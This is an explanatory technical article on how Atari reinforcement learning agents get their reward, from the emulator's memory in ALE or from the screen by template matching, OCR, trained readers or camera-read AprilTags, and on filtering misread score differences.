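# Learning reward and cost from the screen instead of the game engine

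## Where an Atari agent's reward normally comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent receives some information about its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Video games suit this research because they run fast, cost little and already keep score. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *OCAtari* (2023), a paper on detecting objects in Atari games.

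Most Atari agents receive the picture on the screen and little else about the state of the game. In most games the picture includes a score, which a human player reads to see how well the game is going. The agent's reward comes instead from the emulator, the program that imitates the console on a modern computer. Extra code looks up the score in the game's memory and passes the change to the agent as a separate number. Researchers have tried to get the reward from the screen image itself. Part of the reason is practical, since a training program has no convenient memory to read when it works with a real console or a robot in a kitchen. There is also a question of principle about what an agent comes to pursue when its reward depends on what it perceives.

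### Observation, action, policy and return

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), gives the usual formal set-up. At time step t, the agent receives an observation xₜ, here an image of the screen, and picks an action aₜ from a fixed list. The action changes the emulator's internal state and may change the score. The agent then receives the next image and a reward rₜ equal to the change in score. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network.

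The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the game, with later ones counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, and the same reward a thousand steps away adds almost nothing. This is awkward in games, where an action may not affect the score until thousands of steps later.

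A single frame rarely shows everything that is happening in a game. In Pong, for example, it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave their network the last four frames together, called a frame stack, so that it could detect motion.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

The standard software for this work is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) built on Stella, an existing open-source emulator. The Atari console that Stella emulates has a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 possible colours, and its joystick and single button allow 18 different actions. Its working memory holds only 128 bytes, which must store everything that changes during play, including the score.

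Bellemare and colleagues added what they call a game-handling layer to the emulator. This layer is code, specific to each game, that finds the accumulated score and detects the end of the game. The reward at each step is typically the current score minus the score one frame earlier. From here on, "engine" means the program that runs the game and holds its true state, and "engine reward" means the change in score that this program computes from memory.

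ALE's text interface sends the picture and the reward separately, as *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) describes. At every step ALE can send three strings. One lists the 128 bytes of memory, another lists the colours of all 33,600 pixels, and the third gives the game's status and the latest reward. If the third string is "0,1", for example, the 0 means that the game is still going on and the 1 is the reward. At the start of a session, the agent's program sends a line that switches each string on or off. A program that switches on only the screen string gets the same information as somebody watching the television, with no reward and no notice that the game is over. In the C++ and Python interfaces, a function named "act" takes the agent's action and returns the reward.

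The agent's observation is chosen separately from its reward. ALE's current documentation, hosted by the Farama Foundation, lists three forms of observation: the colour image, a greyscale version, or the console's 128 bytes of memory. Bellemare and colleagues tried an agent that observed memory directly and got its reward from the same score code as agents that observed the screen. They were surprised that it did no better than those agents.

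### Decoding a score from memory

Reading a score from memory takes some care because Atari programmers often stored it in a form convenient for display. A byte has eight bits and can hold a whole number from 0 to 255, but many games split it into two four-bit halves and store one decimal digit in each, a format called binary-coded decimal. A comment in OCAtari's source code gives an example from a game's timer. When the timer shows 10 seconds, the byte read as an ordinary integer is 16, because its halves hold 1 and 0, and 1 × 16 + 0 = 16.

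For example, a hypothetical shooting game could store a four-digit score in two bytes, H for the upper two digits and L for the lower two. Dividing either byte by 16 gives its tens digit as the quotient and its units digit as the remainder.

| | H as an integer | L as an integer | Digits in H | Digits in L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shot | 2 | 133 | 0, 2 | 8, 5 | 285 |
| After the shot | 3 | 21 | 0, 3 | 1, 5 | 315 |

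The player has hit a target worth 30 points, so the engine reward for that step is 315 − 285 = 30. A programmer who treated the two bytes as one ordinary number would compute 2 × 256 + 133 = 645 before the shot and 3 × 256 + 21 = 789 after it, a reward of 144. Someone who watched only L, which drops from 133 to 21, might conclude that the player had lost points.

The memory has no labels showing which bytes hold the score or how they encode it. According to the documentation of Gym Retro, a toolkit that does for other consoles roughly what ALE does for the Atari, a single byte can be read in decimal as 129, −127, 81 or 1, depending on the convention the game's programmer followed. The Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* guide, written for a successor to Gym Retro, asks anyone who adds a game to supply a starting state, a reward function, a condition for the end of the game, and a file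 that lists game variables by memory address. So the engine reward is exact, but a person had to find the right bytes and decide how to use them for each game.

An exact reward can still be a poor guide to good play. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that none of their learning agents beat a policy of doing nothing, which never incurs a negative reward because it in effect doesn't play. Later chapters check every substitute reward against the engine reward, which is a good record of changes in the score, though the score may not measure what anybody wanted from the agent.

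### What "learning from pixels" meant

DQN, the network built by Mnih and colleagues, received the change in game score directly as its reward. They wrote that it had no access to the emulator's internal state and learned only from the video, the reward, the signal that the game had ended and the set of possible actions, "just as a human player would". The comparison is less accurate for the reward than for the video, because a human player has to find the score on the screen, read its digits and notice that it has changed, or else infer from an explosion that something good has happened.

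The learning rule shows exactly where that number enters. DQN learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. It stores its experience as records with four parts: the frame stack before the action, the action, the reward, and the frame stack after the action. For each record that it draws from the store, it computes a target

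y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the situation after the action and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. It then moves Q(s, a) a little towards y. If the best next action has an estimated value of 5 and γ is 0.99, the target is 5.95 when r = 1 and 4.95 when r = 0. At the end of a game the target is r alone.

Two of the four parts come from the screen, one from the agent, and r from the engine. The algorithm would run the same way if r came from any other source, so methods that replace the engine reward can leave the rest of the agent unchanged. They still have to handle the end-of-game signal, because it also comes from the engine and a program that only reads the score will not supply it.

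With this arrangement, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with the expert's 31, but fell far short in Seaquest, a submarine game, with 1,705 points to the expert's 28,010. The group's 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the method to 49 games. The agent still observed the game through pixels and received its reward from the engine.

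### What preprocessing does to the printed score

Although the score was on the screen, DQN's network often had little chance of reading it. To save computation, Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale and shrank it from 210 by 160 pixels (height first) to 110 by 84. They then cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area, because the graphics-card code they used for the network required square inputs. The crop removed 26 rows, equivalent to about 50 rows of the original screen. In games that print the score above or below the playing area, this can remove the score too.

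The 2015 version dropped the crop and scaled the whole frame to 84 by 84 pixels, so the score display stayed in the picture but shrank more in height than in width. A digit 8 pixels high and 6 wide ends up about 3 by 3. At that size an 8 and a 0 are hard to tell apart, especially without colour. This didn't affect the reward, which arrived through a separate channel. But a program that reads the score from the screen should use the image from before this processing, even if the policy still uses the small one.

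An event recorded in the game's memory can also be missing from the image a network receives because of timing. DQN chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blinked in time with the skipped frames, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame instead. Many Atari games draw objects only on alternating frames, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

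DQN also clips rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, and leaving zeros unchanged. Scores differ enormously in scale from game to game, and Mnih and colleagues wanted to use one set of training parameters for all seven games. The 30 points in the example above become +1, as would 5 points or 5,000. Clipping limits the size of the learning updates, but Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that it also prevents the agent from distinguishing a large reward from a small one.

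In some games that distinction affects strategy. The Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* page notes that invaders in the back rows are worth more points, and in Breakout the points for a brick depend on its colour. Suppose an agent has time either to hit one target worth 30 points or to hit two worth 5 each. The single target earns more engine reward, 30 to 10, but the pair earns more clipped reward, 2 to 1. Mnih and colleagues trained their agents on clipped rewards but evaluated them on the true game scores. They reported no comparison of training with and without clipping, so their results don't show how much it affected performance.

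Clipping makes the engine reward easier to replace, because a substitute only has to detect whether the score went up, went down or stayed the same, not by how much.

### Reward and cost

Cost is a number the agent tries to keep low, and the word has two uses. Often it is the reward with its sign reversed, c = −r. A point lost in Tennis is then a reward of −1 or a cost of +1, and minimising the total cost is the same as maximising the return.

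In work on safety, cost more often means a separate signal with its own limit. The agent maximizes its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below some bound d. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine has to surface before it runs out of air, and if it fails, the player loses a life but no points. A designer could assign a cost of 1 to each such death and set d to 1 per game. If the designer instead subtracted 100 points from the reward for each death, a policy that regularly drowned to gain 200 points would still come out ahead. The limit would rule out that policy at any score. ALE gives the agent a reward but no cost of this kind, so the designer must compute the cost from the game's memory or detect it on the screen.

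### Four ways to replace the engine reward

The most direct substitute for the game engine's reward is to read the score from the screen. A score reader, which may be a few lines of template matching or a trained network, converts the image of the score into digits, and the reward is the change between successive readings. OpenAI's Universe platform and Physical Atari, which uses a real console and a camera, both used this method. It works only for games that display their score.

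A designer can train a reward model on frames with known rewards, even if the screen shows no score. The model learns to predict the reward from other visible changes, such as a brick disappearing or a ship blowing up. A cost model works the same way, with labels for deaths or collisions. In Atari the labels usually come from the engine, so training the reward model requires access to the game's memory, even though the agent can then play without it.

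When such labels aren't available, an algorithm can learn the reward from people instead. They can play the game, and the algorithm then infers from the recordings what they were trying to achieve. In human preference learning, they watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one. These people may be judging good play rather than counting points, so the learned reward can differ from the score even when the method works as intended.

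The newest option is to ask a general vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Its answer to "what is the score?" or "did the player just lose a life?" becomes the reward or the cost. This requires no labelled frames from the game, but it works only if the model can make out details as small as a few blocky digits or a missile two pixels wide.

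## Reading the printed score from the image

A score reader has to find the screen in the picture, correct its perspective, crop the score display, separate the digits, classify each one and combine them into a number. The difficulty depends mostly on where the picture comes from and what else the game draws near the digits.

### From picture to number

If the game runs on the same computer as the training program, or sends its video through a cable, every frame has the same size and the score appears at the same pixels each time. If a camera films a television instead, the program has to find the screen, which fills only part of the picture. Unless the camera faces the screen squarely, the far edge also appears shorter than the near one.

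A homography, the transformation that relates two views of the same flat surface, undoes this distortion. It takes a point (x, y) in the camera picture to a point (x′, y′) in a straightened picture:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The numbers a to f shift, rotate, stretch and slant the picture. The numbers g and h correct the perspective by making the denominator vary across the picture. Each corner of the screen gives one equation for x′ and one for y′, so four corners are enough to solve for the eight unknowns. The program then fills each pixel of the straightened picture with the colour from the matching point in the camera picture.

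A person can locate the screen's corners by clicking on them once, which works until the camera moves. Markers around the screen let a program find the corners again in every frame.

In many console games the score stays in one place and every digit has the same width, so a programmer can measure the digit positions once and hard-code them. If the first digit starts at pixel column 40 and each digit is 8 columns wide, the third starts at column 56. A browser game may use a font in which a 1 is narrower than a 4. The program then has to find the blank columns between characters or use a network that reads the whole line at once.

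Once the program has classified every digit, it goes through them from left to right, multiplying the total so far by ten and adding the next digit. The digits 2, 0, 3, 8, 0 give 2, then 20, 203, 2,038 and finally 20,380. The size of an error therefore depends on which digit is misread. Mistaking the last 0 for an 8 adds 8 points, and the same mistake in the second digit adds 8,000.

Longer scores also give more chances for a mistake. Suppose a classifier identifies 99% of digits correctly and its errors are independent. It then reads a five-digit score correctly with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, so about one reading in twenty is wrong. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second needs 15 readings a second, and would get a wrong score about every 1.4 seconds. In practice the errors probably come in clumps, since the same reflection or explosion can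 spoil several readings in a row. Their effect on learning depends on how the program turns scores into rewards, which the next chapter covers.

### Matching digits against saved pictures

The simplest classifier compares each digit on the screen with saved pictures of the ten digits and picks the most similar one. A programmer who publishes as jkjung-avt used this method to train a DQN agent on the Famicom Mini, a small Nintendo console with 30 built-in games. They chose the shooting game Galaga largely because its screen looked easy for a program to interpret.

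The preparation took place in an image editor. The programmer opened a few saved frames, marked the exact location of every digit in the score, and cut out one small picture of each digit from 0 to 9. During play, the program takes the pixels at one digit's location and computes their Euclidean distance from each saved picture,

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two pictures. The saved picture at the smallest distance gives the digit. A five-digit score needs 50 comparisons of tiny pictures, which is little enough work to do on every frame. jkjung-avt tried a few other approaches before settling on this one, which "worked reliably enough and was quite efficient", but gave no error rate.

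The program also detects the end of a game by searching the same kind of saved picture for the words "- RESULT -", which Galaga displays at that point. Another function counts the player's remaining fighters.

Template matching is fast because it assumes a lot about the picture, most importantly that the digit is exactly where the programmer measured it. The drawing below uses a hypothetical font, 3 pixels wide and 5 high, to show what happens when the digit is somewhere else. In it, # is a lit pixel with the value 1 and a dot is a dark pixel with the value 0. The last picture shows a 0 cropped one column too far to the left.

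```
  0      8      1      0, misaligned
 ###    ###    .#.    .##
 #.#    #.#    .#.    .#.
 #.#    ###    .#.    .#.
 #.#    #.#    .#.    .#.
 ###    ###    .#.    .##
```

The misaligned 0 differs from the saved 0 in 11 pixels, a distance of √11, or about 3.3. It differs from the saved 1 in only two, a distance of about 1.4, so the reader returns a 1. Even with correct alignment, a spot of glare in the middle of a 0 is enough to turn it into an 8, because the two digits differ in a single pixel. Real Atari digits are larger and leave more room for error, but their shapes are just as blocky.

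A nearest-template reader returns a digit even when none is visible. If an explosion covers the score, one of the ten saved pictures is still the closest match. A programmer can guard against this by discarding any reading whose smallest distance is above some threshold. The digit-reading function that jkjung-avt published has no such check, and Galaga may not need one if nothing passes in front of its score.

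### Off-the-shelf text recognition

An existing text-recognition program, such as the free and widely used Tesseract, would spare the programmer the work of cutting out digits. *OCR in Qwoppy*, a blog post about training an agent to play the browser game QWOP, describes an attempt to use Tesseract. QWOP is a running game that displays the runner's distance in metres, and this number was to be the agent's only input and the source of its reward. With Tesseract the agent managed about one step per second, so ten million steps would take almost four months.

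The programmer suspected that much of the delay came from how the Python package ran Tesseract. It started Tesseract as a separate program for each image, which meant saving the image to disk and loading it again. A more direct connection might have avoided this. The other likely cause was that Tesseract handles many fonts and unusual cases that never occur in QWOP. One step per second is therefore the speed of this particular setup, and not necessarily the limit for general text recognition.

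Accuracy is probably the harder problem. OpenAI ran into it while building Universe, a platform on which agents used games and websites through the screen, keyboard and mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), Tesseract does very well on standard fonts against clean backgrounds, but it does poorly with the varied fonts, moving backgrounds, animations and overlapping objects that are common in games.

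### Networks trained to read scores

After giving up on Tesseract, the QWOP programmer trained a reader for that one game. It has two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. The first scans the image strip by strip, and the second uses the summary to write out the score one character at a time. This design doesn't need a separate step to cut the line into digits.

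The training images required little manual work. The programmer took screenshots until they contained every character that can appear in the score, including the minus sign, the decimal point and the letters of "metres". A script then combined these characters into legal scores and saved each as a black-and-white image. About 80% of the images (1,577) were used for training and the rest for testing.

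The network got 97% of the test data right when it scanned the images from top to bottom, and 87% when it scanned from left to right. *OCR in Qwoppy* does not explain the difference. A line of text is much wider than it is high, so a scan from top to bottom may do better because it has fewer steps over which to lose information. The test images used the same character pictures as the training images, so the 97% measures how well the network handles new combinations of familiar shapes. That is a reasonable test for a game that always prints its score in one font, but a 3% error rate is high for a program that takes several readings a second.

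Universe needed a more general method because its first release contained 1,000 games written for Adobe Flash, a format once common on websites. OpenAI chose them from more than 30,000 Flash games. Universe could still read the reward from memory for the Atari games it included from the Arcade Learning Environment, but the Flash games stored their scores in too many different ways for this to work. Someone would have had to search each game's memory separately, without a common console to narrow the search.

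OpenAI instead trained a convolutional network to read the scores. Such a network passes small filters over the image, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge, and then combines the responses over larger and larger areas. It usually tolerates a shift of a pixel or two much better than a template does. If its training data include digits in front of moving scenery, it can also learn to ignore the scenery. However, it needs labelled examples and more computation for each reading than a template does. It can still fail on a font unlike any in its training data, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

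The score reader ran in the same software container as the game. It read the score from a copy of the screen and sent it to the agent over a different connection from the picture. ALE also gives the agent the picture and reward separately, but here the reward came from pixels.

Of the 1,000 Flash games, 100 had reward functions at release. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the other 900, but reading the screen accurately doesn't help if a game displays no score. The company asked for new games with either an on-screen number or a well-defined objective. It reported that reinforcement learning worked on several of the Flash racing games after some standard adjustments, such as rescaling the rewards, which suggests that the readings were good enough for learning in at least some games. But OpenAI published no error rate in its announcement, and it lacked the memory access needed to check the readings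 against the true scores.

### Reading the score through a camera

All of these projects started from a clean digital picture. John Carmack, the programmer behind Doom and Quake, used a camera instead at his company, Keen Technologies. He presented the results at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Edmonton whose organiser, Amii, later published the talk as *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). The camera filmed a screen connected to an Atari 2600+, a modern version of the old console. Servo motors moved the joystick, and a laptop ran the learning agent in real time.

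Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) describe reading the score reliably as the trickiest part of the project, which surprised Carmack. Other problems included servos and joysticks wearing out and a substantial delay before the robot's actions took effect.

Reading the score from a camera image is harder than recognising the handwritten digits in MNIST, a dataset students have used for decades as a first exercise in image recognition. Every MNIST image contains one digit, already cropped and centred. The robot's software had to locate the digits in a camera picture and keep reading them correctly for hours while an agent learned from the results. Carmack himself asked whether MNIST hadn't already solved the problem, and added that a multimodal language model can read the score off a screenshot. Yet Keen had several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction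 during the public demonstration.

Image quality was part of the problem. Keen Technologies found that a camera resolution of 640 by 480 was fine for learning to play, but that 1920 by 1080 helped with reading scores because the digits are small. The Atari picture has 210 rows, so even if the screen filled the height of the camera's view, the lower resolution would give only 2.3 camera pixels per row. A digit 8 rows high would be 18 camera pixels high, compared with 41 at the higher resolution. At the lower resolution, a two-pixel error in locating a corner would shift nearby digits by almost a full row of the Atari picture. Keen Technologies also advises against the many USB cameras that compress their images as JPEGs, since this adds delay and blurs detail.

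The agent could work with a much poorer image than the score reader could. Keen's slides report that it learned acceptably from a fixed camera with no straightening of the picture, though what it learned didn't transfer to another set-up. A policy network can learn from a skewed picture as long as the skew stays the same. It can also play reasonably well without making out every detail, whereas a score reader returns a wrong number if it confuses two similar shapes.

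Some games caused trouble because they don't keep the score in view. Yar's Revenge, a shooting game, shows it only between levels, so even a perfect digit reader would find nothing to read during play and would get all the points from a level at once after it ended. Berzerk, in which the player fights robots in a maze, moves the score around and displays other things too, so a program that always reads the same rectangle will sometimes read something else. Keen Technologies dropped games like these from the project.

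Q*bert stayed among the eight games that Keen tested. Its player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and the score disappears when the player is at the top. According to the notes, this "isn't fatal". They give no reason, but a likely one is that the game keeps the total while the score is hidden. If the last clear reading was 1,200 and the next is 1,250, the agent can still receive the 50 points, a little late.

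Detecting the loss of a life raised similar difficulties. The slides from Keen Technologies describe score and life detection as "game dependent" and list heuristics, or rules of thumb, as the approach. So the camera project still needed work specific to each game. Instead of finding the score in memory, somebody had to find out where each game displays it and when the game doesn't display it.

### Markers in place of digits

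The same talk introduced a way around the problem, which Keen later developed into a research platform. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), including Carmack, replaced the console with their own device, the Atari Devbox, a small Raspberry Pi computer that runs ALE and shows the game on a 5-inch display. A robot with three servo motors operates an ordinary Atari joystick plugged into the Devbox. The set-up also includes a camera and a desktop computer. The platform costs less than $1,000 to build, according to the paper.

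The Devbox runs the emulator, so its program has the exact reward at every step and draws it on the display next to the game using AprilTags, which are square patterns of black and white cells, somewhat like simple QR codes. Each tag has an identification number. FIRST, which organises robotics competitions for students, uses a family of tags that are 8 cells wide and 8 high. Software can recognise such a tag in a camera image and work out its distance and orientation.

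Tags are much easier to read than digits because their designers chose the patterns for that purpose. Any two tags in the family that FIRST uses differ in at least 11 cells, whereas the 0 and the 8 in the small font above differ in one pixel. A tag detector can also reject a pattern that matches no tag in the family, so a poor picture is more likely to produce no reading than a wrong one.

Four tags with IDs 0 to 3 mark the corners of the game screen. The agent's software finds them in the camera picture, computes the homography and crops the game out. Two more tags on the right side encode the reward, as Javed and colleagues explain in an appendix. The upper one, the value tag, has ID 10 for a reward of zero, 11 for +1 and 12 for −1. The lower one, the change tag, cycles through IDs 15, 16 and 17, moving one step each time a non-zero reward occurs and otherwise staying the same.

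The second tag is necessary because the Devbox displays 60 game frames a second and the camera takes only 30 pictures a second, so a reward can appear and disappear between two pictures. The following table shows the tags for an invented sequence of rewards, with the camera capturing every other game frame. The plainest reading of the paper's description is that the value tag always shows the current frame's reward, and the table is based on that reading.

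| Game frame | Reward | Value tag | Change tag | Captured by the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 15 | yes |
| 2 | +1 | 11 | 16 | no |
| 3 | +1 | 11 | 17 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 17 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 17 | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 17 | no |
| 7 | −1 | 12 | 15 | yes |
| 8 | +1 | 11 | 16 | no |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 16 | yes |

The true rewards add up to +2. A program that used only the value tag would read 0, +1, 0, −1 and 0 from the five captured frames, for a total of 0. The change tag lets it count the rewards it missed. The number of rewards between two pictures is the number of places the tag has moved, or

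(new ID − old ID) mod 3,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. From frame 1 to frame 3 the tag goes from 15 to 17, which makes two rewards. It doesn't move between frames 3 and 5. It then goes from 17 to 15 by frame 7 and from 15 to 16 by frame 9, one reward each time. The total is four, which is correct.

The program can detect a reward without being able to determine its sign. In frame 9, the change tag indicates that a reward occurred, but the value tag has already returned to 10, so the program can't determine whether the player won or lost a point in frame 8. It can assume a +1 in a game without negative rewards. Pong has negative rewards, but its points are far enough apart that the program could fill in the sign if the Devbox left the value tag up for another frame. Javed and colleagues don't describe how their software handles this case.

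The count also fails if three rewards occur between two pictures. Suppose the change tag shows 16 in frame 9, as above, and the camera misses its next picture, in frame 11. The player scores in frames 10, 11 and 12, which moves the tag to 17, 15 and back to 16. In frame 13, when no reward occurs, the camera captures tags 10 and 16, the same tags as in frame 9, so the program records no reward and the agent does not receive the three it earned.

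In normal operation this can't happen, because only two game frames pass between pictures and each can change the tag at most once. A cycle of three IDs is just long enough to distinguish zero, one and two rewards. An error requires a missed picture or an unreadable tag, along with rewards in three of four consecutive game frames. That should be rare even in Ms. Pac-Man, the game with the most frequent rewards in the paper's experiments. The paper's chart for that game shows an average reward below 0.064 per camera frame, or about two rewards a second.

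The tags have only three values, so they give the reward in the clipped form that DQN uses, whereas a digit reader would keep its size. Keen Technologies points out that eating a dot in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points and some bonus items are worth thousands. Both would appear as tag 11.

The tags, however, don't depend on how a game displays its score. Yar's Revenge and Berzerk could deliver a reward at every hit, since ALE reads their scores from memory.

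### Six games and 145 hours

Javed and colleagues tested the platform on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. They ran each game four or five times with the same settings, and each run lasted about five and a half hours, or 600,000 camera frames. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

The agent used an algorithm related to DQN. Its network received the cropped game picture at 128 by 128 pixels, blended with earlier pictures so that moving objects left a trace. The crop removed the tags but kept the game's own score, with each digit reduced to about 5 by 5 pixels. The learning target used the reward from the tags, where DQN uses the reward from the emulator. It also summed the rewards from the next 12 camera frames before adding the network's estimate of later rewards, whereas DQN uses only one reward before the estimate.

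The average reward rose in all six games, and repeated runs gave similar results. This average is the total reward so far divided by the number of steps, so it includes the clumsy play at the start. In Pong it stayed below zero, meaning the agent lost more points than it won over the whole run, though the losses became less frequent. A run on the robot covered about 1.2 million game frames, far fewer than the 200 million (more than a month of continuous play) that Keen Technologies gives as the usual training time for Atari agents.

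In a second experiment, Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours and then tested them on another robot and joystick of the same design. The policies did worse on the new robot in every game. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the team let the agent continue learning on the new robot in Pong and Kangaroo, its performance improved again.

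These experiments show that an agent can learn for hours from a reward that reaches it through a camera. They are limited evidence about reading a printed score, because ALE still computes the reward from the emulator's memory. The Devbox converts that reward into a pattern of light and the agent's software converts it back, so the camera and tags serve the same purpose as a cable.

The paper also doesn't compare tags with digits. It doesn't report how often the software misread a tag, or how the agent would have done with the reward sent by cable. A run with a cable would have separated any loss due to the tags from the effects of the camera picture and the slow joystick. The robot took about 165 milliseconds, or ten game frames, to respond to a signal on the display. The paper makes no progress beyond Carmack's 2025 talk on his original problem of reading the digits of an unmodified game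 reliably enough to train on.

A related robot shows what changes when no engine supplies the number. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, a paper that shares two authors with *Physical Atari*, built a four-legged walking robot with AprilTags on its body. A camera above the robot tracks the tags to determine its position p, and a program computes the reward as the distance it has moved in a chosen direction u:

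rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. If the robot moves 3 centimetres to the right and 4 forward, and u is (0.6, 0.8), the reward is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 centimetres. When the robot leaves a marked circle, the direction u changes to point back towards the centre, so the robot walks back and forth without anyone picking it up. Lupu and colleagues report that two quite different learning algorithms produced competent walking in about an hour.

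Both robots use the same kind of tag, but the Open Ant's tags mark a physical position, and the reward exists only once the program computes it from the camera image. If the position estimate is off by a centimetre, the reward includes that error, and there is no engine reward to check it against.

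## Turning score readings into a usable reward

Once a program can read the score, it gets the reward by subtracting each reading from the next:

r̃ₜ = Ŝₜ₊₁ − Ŝₜ

Ŝₜ is the score read before the agent's action, Ŝₜ₊₁ is the score read after it, and r̃ₜ is the resulting reward. Unlike the scores that ALE takes from memory, a score read from the screen can be wrong. Each reading is used in two subtractions, first as the new score and then as the old one, so one misreading creates two false rewards.

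### What one wrong digit does

A reader with an error rate of 0.1% per digit, a tenth of the rate in the last chapter's example, still misreads about 0.6% of six-digit scores if its errors are independent. At 15 readings a second, that is one misreading every 11 seconds on average.

Suppose the player has 12,340 points, and for a single reading the program returns 092,340 where the screen shows 012,340. The agent gets a reward of +80,000 and then, when the next reading is correct, −80,000. The two add up to zero, but the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the return for the action just before the misreading is too high by

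80,000 − 0.99 × 80,000 = 800.

That is as much as 80 dots in Ms. Pac-Man. The next action has a worse return, because it includes the −80,000 with nothing to offset it.

Even the partial cancellation depends on the learning rule. DQN stores the two rewards in separate records. Its target for the first is 80,000 plus the discounted value of the next situation, which looks like any other moment in the game, so its estimated value doesn't include the −80,000 to come. One update pushes an estimate far too high and the other pushes one far too low. These errors average out over many random misreadings, but slowly in a game where most real rewards are 10 points. An agent that sums 12 rewards before adding an estimate, like the one Javed and colleagues ran on their robot, is less vulnerable to this because 11 of the 13 targets that the misreading affects contain both false rewards.

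A long misreading is worse than a brief one. If glare keeps the false 9 in place for 100 decisions, the −80,000 is discounted to about −29,300, and the agent keeps a net gain of about 50,700. If the game ends before the reading is corrected, the agent keeps all 80,000.

The reward tags on the Physical Atari robot avoid part of this problem. The value tag shows the reward itself, so misreading it once causes one error. The change tag still depends on comparing pictures. Misreadings should be rare, but if the software reads tag 15 as 16 in one picture and correctly in the next, it counts one false event and then two more, because the cycle runs from 16 through 17 back to 15.

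### Three filters

The table shows how three common remedies handle the same misreading. The readings are 012,340; 092,340; 012,340; 012,350; and 012,350. Only the second is wrong, and the player earns 10 points between the third and fourth readings.

| Rule | 2nd reading | 3rd reading | 4th reading | 5th reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Plain difference | +80,000 | −80,000 | +10 | 0 |
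| Clipped difference | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Two equal readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Increases only | +80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping reduces the error left after discounting from 800 to 0.01. But a false reward is now as large as a real one, whichever digit was misread. With a misreading every 11 seconds, a player who scores every 10 seconds gets about twice as many false rewards as real ones. Clipping can also erase a real reward. If the player earns 10 points just as the misreading ends, the score difference is −79,990, which clips to −1.

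A stricter program accepts a new score only after two equal readings in a row. This removes the two false rewards but delays real ones by one reading, or about 67 milliseconds. A wrong score now gets through only if it appears twice in a row. If errors are independent, this happens about once in 28 hours when each digit is equally likely to turn into any of the other nine, and about once in three hours when a given digit always turns into the same wrong one. Neither figure holds when errors come in clumps, such as when glare produces the same wrong score in consecutive readings.

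Waiting for agreement also causes trouble when the score changes at every reading, for example while a game counts up a bonus. No two readings agree until the counting stops, so the whole bonus arrives as one reward. The total is right, but if the program clips its rewards, a long series of +1s becomes a single +1.

In many games the score never falls, so a programmer might ignore every reading below the highest one accepted so far. This filter works well when a reading is too low. If the program reads 002,340 for 012,340, the filter discards it. A reading that is too high gives the worst result in the table. If the program reads 092,340 instead, the agent keeps a false reward of 80,000 and gets no reward for the next 80,000 points it earns, because the filter ignores correct readings until the score passes 092,340. If the game ends at 30,000 points, the agent gets no further reward.

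The program can avoid this by comparing each reading only with the previous one and replacing negative differences with zero. The false 80,000 stays, but later points still count. A limit on single increases would stop the 80,000 but not a wrong tens digit. Setting that limit requires somebody to look up the largest award in the game. Requiring two equal readings as well as limiting increases handles most isolated errors, but neither helps with a mistake that is both plausible and persistent.

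### Rollovers and new games

Some correct readings look like errors. A six-digit display has no room for a seventh digit, so a player with 999,990 points who earns 20 more sees 000,010. The plain difference is −999,980, and a filter that accepts only increases would pay almost nothing from then on. The program can measure the change around the cycle of a million possible scores instead:

r̃ = ((new − old + 500,000) mod 1,000,000) − 500,000

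For the rollover this gives 500,020 − 500,000 = 20. The formula assumes that no single reward reaches half a million points. It also changes the effect of some misreadings. For example, if a score of 012,340 is read as 812,340, the formula gives −200,000, while the plain difference gives +800,000.

Starting a new game also resets the score to zero. If the program treats this as an ordinary change, a player who finished with 12,340 points gets a reward of −12,340, and the undiscounted rewards of every game add up to zero however well the agent played. The program has to recognise the end of the game, give no reward for the drop, and start again from the new score. This requires a second detector, like the one that searched for "- RESULT -" in Galaga.

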